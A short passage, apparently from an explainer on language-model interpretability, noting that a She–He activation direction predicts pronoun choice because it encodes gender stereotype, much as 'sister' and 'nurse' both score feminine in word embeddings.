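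Walking past a store is almost no evidence of a person's gender. The *She*–*He* direction predicts the model's choice of pronoun here because it includes the stereotype, just as both *sister* and *nurse* score as feminine on *she* minus *he* in a word embedding.
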